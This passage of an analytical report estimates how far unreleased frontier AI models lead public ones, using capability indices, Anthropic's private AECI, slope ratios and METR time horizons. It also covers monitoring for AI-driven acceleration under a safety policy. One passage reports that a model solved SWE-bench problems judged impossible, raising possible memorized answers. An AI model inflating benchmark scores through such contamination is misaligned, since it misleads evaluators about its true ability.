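The number of questions also matters, because a model can score slightly higher or lower by luck. The ranges below assume that each answer is either right or wrong and that the two models' errors are independent.

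| | Slope 0.21 | Slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 2.2 points | 5.8 points |
| Trend-months at 14 points a year | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 90% range with 1,000 questions | 1.0 to 2.8 months | 2.5 to 7.4 months |
| 90% range with 100 questions | −1.0 to 4.8 months | −2.7 to 12.6 months |

With 100 questions, the result is compatible with no lead. The ranges would be narrower if both models tended to fail on the same questions. But they don't account for the error that arises because a model can be better at one test than its general capability would suggest.

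The estimated lead can also depend considerably on the shape of the curve when scores are near 100%, where the strongest models often are. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data about as well as the S-shaped curve. On a straight line, going from 85% to 90% takes the same increase in capability as going from 50% to 55%. If the line is as steep as the S-curve is at its midpoint, the gap on the ARC-AGI-like test falls from 2.2 points to about one, and the lead falls from 1.9 months to 0.8. A line fitted to real scores would probably be less steep, which would reduce the difference between the two estimates.

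If nobody has published a test's slope, an outsider can use the test's past scores. On Epoch's benchmark of IKEA furniture assembly, which tests reasoning about photographs, scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. The logarithm of the odds, the quantity inside the brackets above, rose by 2.33. An unreleased model that scored 90% would be 0.81 above the 80% model, or about three and a half months ahead at the same pace. This method avoids the index, but it measures progress on one narrow task and assumes that the rapid gains would have continued.

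### Error ranges in months

Uncertainty in an index score makes the estimate in months uncertain too. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from 158.9 to 164.9. GPT-5 is an anchor and has no interval, so the gap between the two models was 8.9 to 14.9 points, or 7.7 to 12.8 trend-months at exactly 14 points a year.

The pace is also uncertain. Epoch's line with one bend gives a range of 13 to 18 points a year, or roughly 16% either side of its central estimate. Treating the two errors as independent gives a combined range of about 7 to 13 months around the estimate of ten. The actual time was eight and a half months, which is within that range.

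Short leads are harder to establish. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.8 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro, which is less than one month of progress at the trend rate. Each model's interval extends about three points either way. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 90% range would run from Fable 5 being three months behind to more than four months ahead. The real range is narrower because the two scores share some of their error.

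Epoch's Bayesian method accounts for these shared errors, but only for models in the index. For a hidden model outside the index, an outsider has to guess how large the errors are.

### Does an index point always mean the same thing?

The look-up uses only the order of the scores, so changing the scale without reordering the models would leave the dates unchanged. For example, if Epoch stretched the cybersecurity index so that every point above 150 counted double, GLM-5.3 would move from 160 to 170, GPT-5.4 from 157 to 164 and GPT-5.5 from 162 to 174. GLM-5.3 would still be between the other two models, and so still six to seven months behind.

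Dividing the score gap by the yearly rate also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the index. At 14 points a year, a hidden model that scores 184, ten points above Fable 5.2, would be 8.6 months ahead. But if two points above 174 represent only as much progress as one point below it, the lead would be 4.3 months. Outsiders can't check this against release dates because no public model scores above 174.

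Even with plenty of data, the distances between models on the index depend on modelling assumptions. Replacing the S-shaped curve that Epoch chose with another could keep nearly the same ranking while changing the distances. The calculation also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the scores would show which models are better but not by how much.

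This matters for the trend because many recent benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The speed-up of 2024 might therefore partly reflect a change in the tests. It is plausible that these skills matter more as models become more capable, which would justify the change, but benchmark scores alone cannot show whether this is true.

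The best reply is that trend-months only require the public frontier to gain index points at a steady rate, even if those points don't measure equal amounts of intelligence. A distorted scale would affect both the gap and the trend, so dividing the gap by the trend would remove much of the distortion. The frontier did rise steadily for two years. It gained about 25 points from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and the record-setting models typically strayed from a straight line by only a little over one point.

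This reply is convincing for models within the range of public models, and fairly convincing for a hidden model a few points beyond it, since a gradual distortion has little effect over that distance. It is much weaker for a lead of 10 or 20 points. Few public models have done well on the benchmarks that could measure such a lead, so the index is least reliable there.

### Release dates and internal dates

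Epoch dates models by their public release, but the labs had them earlier. One Epoch table lists OpenAI's o3 as published on December 20, 2024, and released on April 16, 2025. If the model announced in December was as strong as the one released in April, OpenAI's internal frontier reached o3's score almost four months before the public frontier did. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google DeepMind gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, about two weeks before the public got it. Google DeepMind's staff must have had the model even earlier.

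If every model had the same release lag, using internal dates would move the whole trend line earlier without changing its slope. A score gap would still convert to the same number of trend-months, but some of those months would reflect the normal release delay. Suppose labs normally release a model three months after they start using it, and a lab has just finished one that is 4.3 trend-months ahead of the public frontier. Three of those months are the normal delay, which probably applies to rivals' newest models too, so only the remaining 1.3 months suggest that the lab is unusually far ahead.

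A changing release lag does alter the slope of the public trend. Suppose the public frontier gains 28 points in two years, or 14 a year, while the release lag grows from one month to four. The labs finished the same models over only 21 months, a pace of 16 points a year. The public trend therefore understates the labs' pace when the release lag is growing and overstates it when the lag is shrinking.

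The same problem affects measurements of the gap between open and closed models. Epoch notes that closed labs don't always release their most capable models, so its four-month estimate probably understates how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

The 2024 speed-up appears to have started before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch's 90% range for the date of the bend ends on August 19, 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same puzzle about METR's time horizons, where the faster trend began around February or March 2024. OpenAI must have had reasoning models before September, but this release lag doesn't explain the early start, because unreleased models could not raise a trend built from public releases. The post also points out that several models without built-in reasoning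 are on the faster trend. Some of the speed-up may therefore have had a cause other than reasoning models, although the jump between Epoch's two lines could also have made the bend appear too early.

### When the pace changes

The steeper the trend, the fewer months a given score gap represents. A five-point lead equals ten months of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models, but only 4.3 months at the pace of reasoning models.

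When progress is accelerating, a given score gap represents fewer months looking forward than looking back. Suppose the frontier is now gaining 14 points a year, and that this pace increases by 7 points a year every year. At the current pace, a seven-point gap is six months. But the frontier took seven months to gain its last seven points and will take only 5.4 months to gain the next seven. Someone who wants to know when public models will match an unreleased one needs the 5.4-month figure, which depends on a forecast of the pace.

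In autumn 2026, it was hard to tell whether the pace had changed. From its September data, Epoch calculated a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score 90% of the time. To do this, Epoch refitted the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index and allowed for the usual scatter of models around the line. The range for early November was about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2's score of 174 was at the upper edge. That score could reflect an unusually good model or the start of a faster trend, and whether to use 14 or 16.6 points a year depends on which it is.

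Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models were about to arrive. Converting a score gap into months would have produced a much larger error. Just before OpenAI released o1-mini, the best public model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.0. An outsider who knew that o1-mini would score 136.6 and divided the gap by 6 points a year would have put OpenAI 13 months ahead. DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-mini's score a little over four months after o1-mini's release.

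## Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's own index, April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, but gave access only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. Nine days later it released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone and conceded that this model was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

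Outsiders had more data than usual on the withheld model. Anthropic had scored it on a private version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), and published a chart of the results in the model's system card, the report on abilities and risks that accompanies a new model. Even so, estimates of the model's lead ranged from about one month to almost nine.

### How Anthropic built the AECI

Anthropic copied Epoch's method but used more data. It combined Epoch's public scores with its own in a dataset of about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Epoch's index uses 41 benchmarks.

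The calculation can place private and public tests on one scale only if some models have taken both kinds. Anthropic's dataset has little of this overlap, so a small error in the overlapping results can shift all of Anthropic's models relative to everyone else's. For example, if Anthropic ran the few shared tests with better prompts than outside testers used, its models would appear too strong compared with OpenAI's, while the distances between Claude models would hardly change. Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values directly with Epoch's. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, scored 155.2 on Epoch's index but only about 152.5 on the AECI, according to *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis from May 2026.

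Anthropic also made a mistake when it set the scale. Epoch gives the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a value of 130, but in its first chart Anthropic accidentally gave that value to the improved October 2024 version, which had the same name. The October version is closer in ability to GPT-5, the other anchor on Epoch's scale, so fixing the distance between them at 20 points would have stretched the whole scale. The statistical consultant Alexander Barry pointed out the error in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, and Anthropic corrected it in the system card for Opus 4.7.

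The score for Mythos Preview is uncertain because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it, and few can distinguish it from a slightly weaker or stronger model. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that contained 95% of the results. The resulting error bars for Mythos Preview are large but probably still too narrow, because any two recalculations share most of their benchmarks and so differ less than results from entirely new sets of tests would. If the index were a simple average of benchmark scores, the correct range would be about twice as wide.

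These recalculations could include only tests that Anthropic runs. The company called the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could emphasize or play down the model's strengths. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks internally, and acknowledged that this is also a form of selection.

### The slope ratio and where to put the bend

Anthropic built the index to watch for acceleration in AI progress. One threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, is a "dramatic acceleration" that probably results from AI doing AI research. Anthropic takes this to mean two years of progress in one year.

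To measure the pace, Anthropic used the slope ratio from the Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues. It kept the best setting of each Claude model, dropped any model that did not set a new company record, and fitted a line with one bend to the rest. It tried the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an online essay about the jump, gives the slopes for two of them:

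| Position of the bend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The pace before the bend is almost the same in both cases, but the pace after it more than doubles when the bend moves by ten weeks. To see why, suppose a lab has been gaining 15 points a year and announces a model six points above its trend line. If the bend is two months before the announcement, the lab gained the six extra points in a sixth of a year, which adds 36 points a year to the pace and gives a slope ratio of 3.4. If the bend is four and a half months before, the same six points add 16 points a year, and the ratio is 2.1. If the bend is a year before, the ratio is 1.4. The model is 4.8 months ahead of the trend in all three cases.

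The slope ratio therefore depends heavily on how much time the analyst allows for the jump. It is a poor measure of a lead, and a single unusually good model can make it very large. Only eight record-setting models came before Mythos Preview. If the bend is placed at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only newer model on the steep part of the line. False alarms were also common when Ho and colleagues tried their version of this test on simulated data.

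Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and found the ratio relatively stable. It also noted that its past trend had been steady enough that a real departure from it would stand out. But it wrote that it did not know whether future models would continue the faster trend.

### Three estimates of the lead

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* makes two estimates from the chart. The first uses scores read by eye, about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At the old pace of 15.7 points a year, that eight-point gain would take about six months. The second multiplies the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by the slope ratio of 4.28, which gives 8.6 months.

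In the later system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, this time on the corrected scale. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, or 5.1 months.

The 5.1 months answer a different question from the other two figures. They measure how far ahead of schedule Anthropic was on April 7: on its old trend, the company would have reached this score around September 10. The six months and the 8.6 months measure how much progress Anthropic made after Opus 4.6, including the two months of progress that everyone would have expected in that time. Adding or subtracting those two months makes the figures comparable:

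| Method | Progress since Opus 4.6 | Ahead of schedule on April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chart reading (8 points at 15.7 a year) | 6.1 months | 4.1 months |
| Slope ratio (4.28 × 2 months) | 8.6 months | 6.6 months |
| Distance from the trend line (5.8 points at 13.6 a year) | 7.1 months | 5.1 months |

The error in the scale has almost no effect on these figures. On the corrected chart, the essay puts the scores at roughly 152 and 159, a gap of seven points instead of eight. Seven points at 13.6 points a year take 6.2 months, almost the same as eight points at 15.7, because the error had stretched the gap and the trend by about the same proportion.

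The chart reading gives a smaller lead than the distance from the trend line does because it assumes that Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line. On the corrected scale, Opus 4.6 appears to have been about one point above the line, which is equivalent to roughly one month.

The slope ratio is harder to reconcile with the chart. A pace of 67.4 points a year would produce 11 points in two months, but the chart shows a gain of about eight. The fitted line may have run below Opus 4.6, since it need not pass through every model, and its steep part would then have to rise more than eight points to reach Mythos Preview. Anthropic may also have dated Mythos Preview earlier than April 7, which would make the interval shorter than two months and the expected gain smaller.

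The distance from the trend line is the most reliable measure of how far ahead of schedule Mythos Preview was, because it uses all eight earlier models and doesn't depend on a bend in the trend. Reading the chart is the most direct way to estimate how much stronger it was than the previous Claude model. *How good is Mythos?* used its own reading of the chart to estimate that the model was five to seven months ahead of Anthropic's trend.

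### Opus 4.7 was back on the trend

Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the same 13.6-point trend line, which is within the usual scatter. Its release on April 16 cut Mythos Preview's lead over the best public Claude model from about seven points to about 4.5, or from about six trend-months to four. Anthropic released the next public model, Opus 4.8, in May. It still scored lower than Mythos Preview, although Anthropic compared the two on a smaller set of tests.

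Opus 4.7 makes it less likely that Anthropic's overall progress had sped up by April. Mowshowitz concluded in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model. On this view, Anthropic made a one-time gain from the increase in size, while its Opus models kept improving at their old pace.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reaches a similar conclusion with less confidence. It cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new class of Anthropic models, larger than Opus, and a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic used about 10^27 arithmetic operations to train it. That is roughly what the industry's long-run trend in training computation would predict, but it could still have been a large step for Anthropic. If the jump came from a one-time increase in size, later models could return to the slower pace, and the essay calls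 Mythos Preview a probable outlier.

The result for Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic announced the two models nine days apart, so Mythos Preview could have helped with Opus 4.7 only while Mythos Preview was in internal use. Opus 4.7 also did not set a company record, so it had no effect on the slope ratio. Only the next record-setting model could show whether the frontier had stayed on the steeper line.

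### Anthropic's explanation of the jump

All but the lowest of Anthropic's slope ratios could have met the company's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI had caused the acceleration. Anthropic argued that it had not. The people behind the advances told the company in interviews that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details of the advances were commercially or scientifically sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail.

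Also, if AI did help to build Mythos Preview, the help came from the older models that Anthropic had at the time, so the slope up to April could not show what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors.

Anthropic also followed up several early reports from staff that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case, the contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what staff had first described. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Employees reported large productivity gains, but Anthropic estimated that these would less than double the overall pace of progress, because promising ideas still have to be tested in large experiments, which need computing power.

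The argument about timing is sound, but it doesn't rule out a later speedup. The interviews could establish what caused the jump, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's report of what people said in them. Opus 4.7 returned to the trend, which does fit the company's account, since an acceleration from AI assistance should also have raised the scores of the other models Anthropic was building at the time.

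The cause of the jump also affects how long a five-month lead is likely to last. If it was a new model size, rivals can match it by training a model of similar size, perhaps one they have already started. If it was a research idea that others don't have, the old trend is little help in predicting how soon they will find it.

### Did Anthropic's own tests exaggerate the jump?

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimizes its models more heavily for its private benchmarks than for outside ones. Engineers who see a test every day tend to fix the weaknesses it reveals, so scores on that test can rise faster than general ability.

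*How good is Mythos?* provides a partial check. It runs Epoch's published code on the Mythos Preview scores that Anthropic reported for public benchmarks Epoch uses, and estimates an ECI of 160.35. Replacing one coding benchmark with a better one and adding a few others raises the estimate to 161.5. The paper also converts the AECI score to Epoch's scale, using the models that have scores on both, and gets 161.

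The private and public tests therefore give roughly the same estimate of Mythos Preview's strength. This is evidence against the idea that the private tests exaggerated this particular jump. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic optimizes for its tests in general, because converting between the scales would hide any benefit that every Claude model shared equally. The public scores also come from tests that Anthropic ran itself.

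At least one of Mythos Preview's public scores looks too high. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software, and found that about 82 were extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A model without prior knowledge of the answers could therefore hardly score above 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it passed more than half of the faulty problems. It may have learned some of the answers during training. Anthropic investigated this and concluded that memorization was not the main reason for the model's improvement.

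Mythos Preview's lead varied widely from test to test. It was ten months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Verified, about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, which replaced that test, and little more than one month ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information online, it scored 86.9%, below the 90.1% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Leaving SWE-bench Pro out of the larger set of benchmarks would lower the estimated ECI by 0.9 points, or almost a month of progress.

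### Predicting time horizons from the AECI

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete, offered another check. They do not rely on Anthropic's benchmarks, so they could show that a forecast based on the AECI was wrong.

Anthropic published its AECI values only as a chart, so Barry extracted the numbers from the image. He compared them with METR's existing time horizons for earlier models and found that the logarithm of the horizon increased almost exactly linearly with the AECI. For tasks that a model completes half the time, the linear fit explained more than 99% of the variation. It implied that the time horizon doubles with a gain of about four AECI points.

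By extending the line, Barry forecast a time horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview at a 50% success rate and 5.5 hours at 80%. For Opus 4.7, the forecasts were 18.8 and 2.6 hours. Barry warned that METR could not confirm a 40-hour horizon because its longest task takes a person 30 hours, and suggested judging the forecasts at the 80% success rate instead.

Other forecasters used the same approach with different inputs. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used a capability score based on results the labs had reported, fitted the relationship on 14 models, and forecast about 16 hours at 50% and two to three hours at 80%. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and applied the slope ratio of 4.28 to its growth, which gave 87 hours.

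On May 8, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results.

| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the slope ratio | 87 hours | – |
| Barry's forecast from the AECI | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Donahue's forecast | about 16 hours | 2 to 3 hours |
| METR's measurement | at least 16 hours (95% range 8.5 to 55) | 3.1 hours |

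METR declined to give an exact figure for the 50% horizon. When METR (2026) expanded its test suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR estimates that only five take 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, one more success or failure can change the result considerably. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR maintained that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones. The upper end of the range is therefore informative, and the 87-hour forecast is well above it.

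Barry's forecast of 40.3 hours is inside METR's range, but the range also includes 10 hours and 50 hours, so the agreement means little. At the 80% success rate, where METR has many more tasks of the right length, Barry's forecast was almost twice the measured 3.1 hours, and Donahue's was closer. On Barry's line, a horizon of 3.1 hours corresponds to a model only about one point above Opus 4.7, well below the score Anthropic gave Mythos Preview.

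This does not prove that the AECI overrated the model. METR tested an early version, while Anthropic's index may have used a later and stronger one. The forecast also extrapolated beyond the models Barry had used to fit the line. A near-perfect fit to past models may not hold for a much stronger one, especially when the fit is based on a limited number of points.

The 80% horizons can also give a rough estimate of the lead without an index. The horizon rose from 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 3 hours 6 minutes for the early Mythos Preview, or about 1.4 doublings. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates by eye that this horizon had been doubling every three to four months since 2024. At that pace, the increase represents four to six months of progress, close to the six months from the chart reading. An organisation outside Anthropic measured these horizons, using tasks that Anthropic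 did not choose.

### When public models reached the same level

The AECI trend contains only Claude models, so it doesn't show that part of the apparent jump was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. On Epoch's scale, Mythos Preview was an estimated five to six points above Opus 4.6, but only about two to three points above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, which scored 158.6.

*How good is Mythos?* therefore found a much smaller lead over the industry-wide trend. The estimate of 160.35 put the model about one month ahead, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. The estimate of 161.5 put it two months ahead, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months.

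Even this lead may partly result from how the analysis dated the models. It used the general release date for every other model but had to use the announcement date for Mythos Preview. Customers first got a model of this class on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos 5 model with additional safeguards. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on that day, the model would have been on the industry trend or about a month behind it.

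GPT-5.5 Pro, released before the end of April, scored 161.7 in Epoch AI's data, so a public model matched the estimated level of Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement. The two scores are close and uncertain enough that either model could have been the stronger one. Anthropic's own customers waited two months for Fable 5, which scored 162.5, but would have waited until September on the company's old trend.

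The result was different for cybersecurity, the skill Mythos Preview was best known for, and the estimates changed within weeks. In May, *How good is Mythos?* pooled the available cybersecurity tests and put the model less than one month ahead of the trend, level with GPT-5.5. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead (90% range: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead.

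Epoch AI gives two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had seemed equal. First, some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, instead of the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Second, several of the first tests were close to saturation, and harder ones, in which models write working attacks on known software flaws, appeared only later.

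Epoch's larger figure applies mainly to writing such attacks. Evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding new flaws was weaker, because companies were spending far more on looking for them at the same time. The release of Fable 5 in June did not give the public these skills, since its safeguards block high-risk cybersecurity tasks.

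## When the lab chooses the benchmarks: Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, seven weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview and set no record. Anthropic used 11 evaluations to place Opus 4.8 on the AECI, Anthropic's private version of the ECI, down from 25 for earlier launches. Anthropic neither named the 11 nor explained why it used fewer.

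### Eleven tests instead of 25

The change also altered the scores of models that Anthropic had already charted. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a follow-up to the forecasts for Mythos Preview, Barry noticed that every value on the new chart was slightly different and inferred that Anthropic had recalculated them all from the smaller set.

| | 25 evaluations (April) | 11 evaluations (May) |
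|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 159 | 158.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 155.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 154.5 | 154.1 |
| Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 | about 4.5 points (4.0 months) | 4.2 points (3.7 months) |

The April scores are approximate because they were read from a chart. The April gap is more reliable because Anthropic published each model's distance from its trend line. The figures in months are based on Anthropic's old trend of 13.6 points a year.

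Dropping more than half of the tests therefore shortened the estimated lead by only about a week. Because the lead didn't grow, there is no sign that Anthropic picked the 11 tests to make its hidden model look better. The release of Opus 4.8 had a larger effect, reducing Mythos Preview's lead over the best public Claude model to 2.8 points, or 2.5 months.

The scores changed more than the gap did. Mythos Preview scored about 161 on Anthropic's first chart, about 159 after Anthropic corrected the scale, and 158.3 on the smaller set. An outsider who subtracted Opus 4.8's May score from Mythos Preview's first score would get a lead of 5.5 points, almost twice the correct figure.

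Barry's forecasts also changed. The predicted time horizon at an 80% success rate fell from 5.5 to 4.6 hours for Mythos Preview and from 2.6 to 2.2 hours for Opus 4.7, although neither model had changed. These horizons had been doubling every three to four months, so the drop equals almost a month of progress.

A smaller set also makes each score less precise. If the errors on different tests are independent, the error range around an average of 11 results is about 50% wider than around an average of 25.

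Anthropic wrote that its slope ratios were unchanged, because it calculates them only from record-setting models and Opus 4.8 was not one. Adding Opus 4.8 would indeed leave the ratios unchanged, but the tests also changed, and the record-setting models' scores moved too. Ratios recalculated from the new scores could have been slightly different.

A different selection of benchmarks could have changed the gap much more. The same system card compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8 on two cybersecurity tests, with Opus 4.8's safeguards switched off. On CyberGym, in which models reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.8%. On the other test, Mythos Preview wrote a working attack on the Firefox browser in 70.8% of trials and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. In the logarithm of the odds, which the ECI formula converts into index points, the Firefox gap is more than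 11 times the CyberGym gap. The two tests may have different slopes, which would change that ratio. Even so, 11 tests like the Firefox one would probably give Mythos Preview a far longer lead than 11 tests like CyberGym.

### Anthropic's index and Epoch's

Epoch has scored the same Opus models on its public index, the ECI, at 155.0 for Opus 4.6, 155.9 for Opus 4.7 and 157.7 for Opus 4.8. The table converts the steps between models into trend-months on each index, using 13.6 points a year for the AECI and 14 for the ECI. The ECI column uses the outside estimates of 160.35 and 161.5 for Mythos Preview.

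| | AECI | Epoch's ECI | Actual months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview | 2.5 | 2.2 to 3.2 | – |

The indices disagree most about Opus 4.7, which was on schedule according to the AECI but gained much less than expected on Epoch's index. Epoch's 90% intervals for these models extend almost two points in either direction, so noise could explain the difference. The indices agree on Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8.

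In spring 2026, though, they seemed to conflict. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd pointed out that outsiders' estimates put Mythos Preview on Epoch's trend, while Anthropic's chart showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess was that the AECI contains more coding tasks and more agentic tasks (those in which a model works through many steps on its own), while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's index. Todd preferred Anthropic's index for judging whether AI was starting to speed up AI research, because agentic coding matters more for that.

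A reader of the essay objected that both figures used the same data, because the estimate on Epoch's scale was the AECI score converted to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. A footnote in the essay confirms this, so a different mix of tests cannot explain that conflict. The better explanation is that Anthropic's trend line included only Claude models, while the outsiders' covered the whole industry.

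Todd may still be right about what the AECI contains. AECI scores correspond closely to METR's time horizons, which makes sense if the index includes many agentic coding benchmarks. Evidence also suggests that such a mix would favour Claude. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software engineering than their overall scores would predict, and worse on mathematics, although the shortfall in mathematics was less than one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

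An index with more coding would therefore place Claude models higher relative to OpenAI's. But it would widen one Claude model's lead over another only if the stronger model had a greater advantage in coding than the weaker one.

### GPT-6 Astra, ahead and behind

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became public in September 2026, so Epoch could compare it with rivals in individual subjects. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method, which keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability from its scores in one subject. The model needs results on at least two benchmarks in that subject. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as Epoch would expect from a model with an overall score of 160.

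The table converts Lee's overall and subject scores for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 into months. Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record.

| Tests counted | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Astra's position at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 164 | 1.7 months ahead |
| Mathematics | 170 | about 164 (assumed) | about 5 months ahead |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 | 2.6 months behind |

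The mathematics row is based on the assumption that Fable 5.1 scores about the same in mathematics as overall, as Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did. If it does, an outsider who counted only mathematics and one who counted only software engineering would estimate gaps almost eight months apart for the same two models.

The mix of tests can decide which model ranks first. Suppose an index averaged only these two subjects. Astra would be six points ahead in mathematics and three behind in the other, so it would lead if mathematics had more than a third of the weight and trail if it had less. A lab could therefore put its own model first by adding a few tests in the subject where its model does better, without altering any score.

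Estimates in months are rougher here than for the general index. Epoch AI warns that the subject scores cannot show whether models are improving faster in mathematics or in software engineering, because its method makes every subject rise at the same overall pace. The rate of 14 points a year therefore comes from the general index. If models were improving unusually fast in mathematics, rivals might close a six-point gap in less than five months. Subject scores are also noisier because they use fewer tests.

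Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar profile. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked it first overall but found it poor at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. They left out government and real estate because they wanted to measure the work in which the best models are most valuable.

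No choice of subjects is neutral, but some suit a given question better than others. Someone who wants to know whether a hidden model could speed up AI research should probably give software engineering more weight than mathematics. By that standard, Astra was behind Fable 5.1, even though Astra was ahead on Epoch's overall index.

### Why one number hides the difference

The ECI gives each model a single capability score, which works well if a model that is better at one kind of task is usually better at the others. The Rosetta Stone paper's results suggest that this is mostly true, but Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialized model can get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

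Epoch also looked for patterns in benchmark scores that general capability does not explain. The main one is a second dimension it named "Claudiness", after the Claude models, which have the most of it. Models high in Claudiness are better at agentic tasks than their general capability would suggest, and worse at mathematics and interpreting images. Two models with the same general capability can differ consistently in what they do well, and a single score treats this difference as noise.

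In September 2026, researchers extended the index from one ability to four. They started by comparing models with people. A single ranking cannot fit the results of both, because most people solve ARC-AGI's visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on expert-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

In the extended version, each benchmark has a difficulty and a weight for each of four abilities. The calculation multiplies each of a model's abilities by its weight, adds the results and subtracts the difficulty. An S-shaped curve then converts the total into an expected score, which is never below what random guessing would earn. Because the weighted abilities are added together, a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

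Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and the average test-taker had about six. With so little data, repeated runs of the calculation found different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore assumed that human experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. With both assumptions, the runs found the same four abilities, and the calculation predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version did.

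| Ability | Typical tests | Best models compared with people, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic work | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unclear, since no frontier model had taken the main tests |

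The human comparisons are uncertain. Four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups differently, and the science result may depend more on how much models remember than on their ability to do research.

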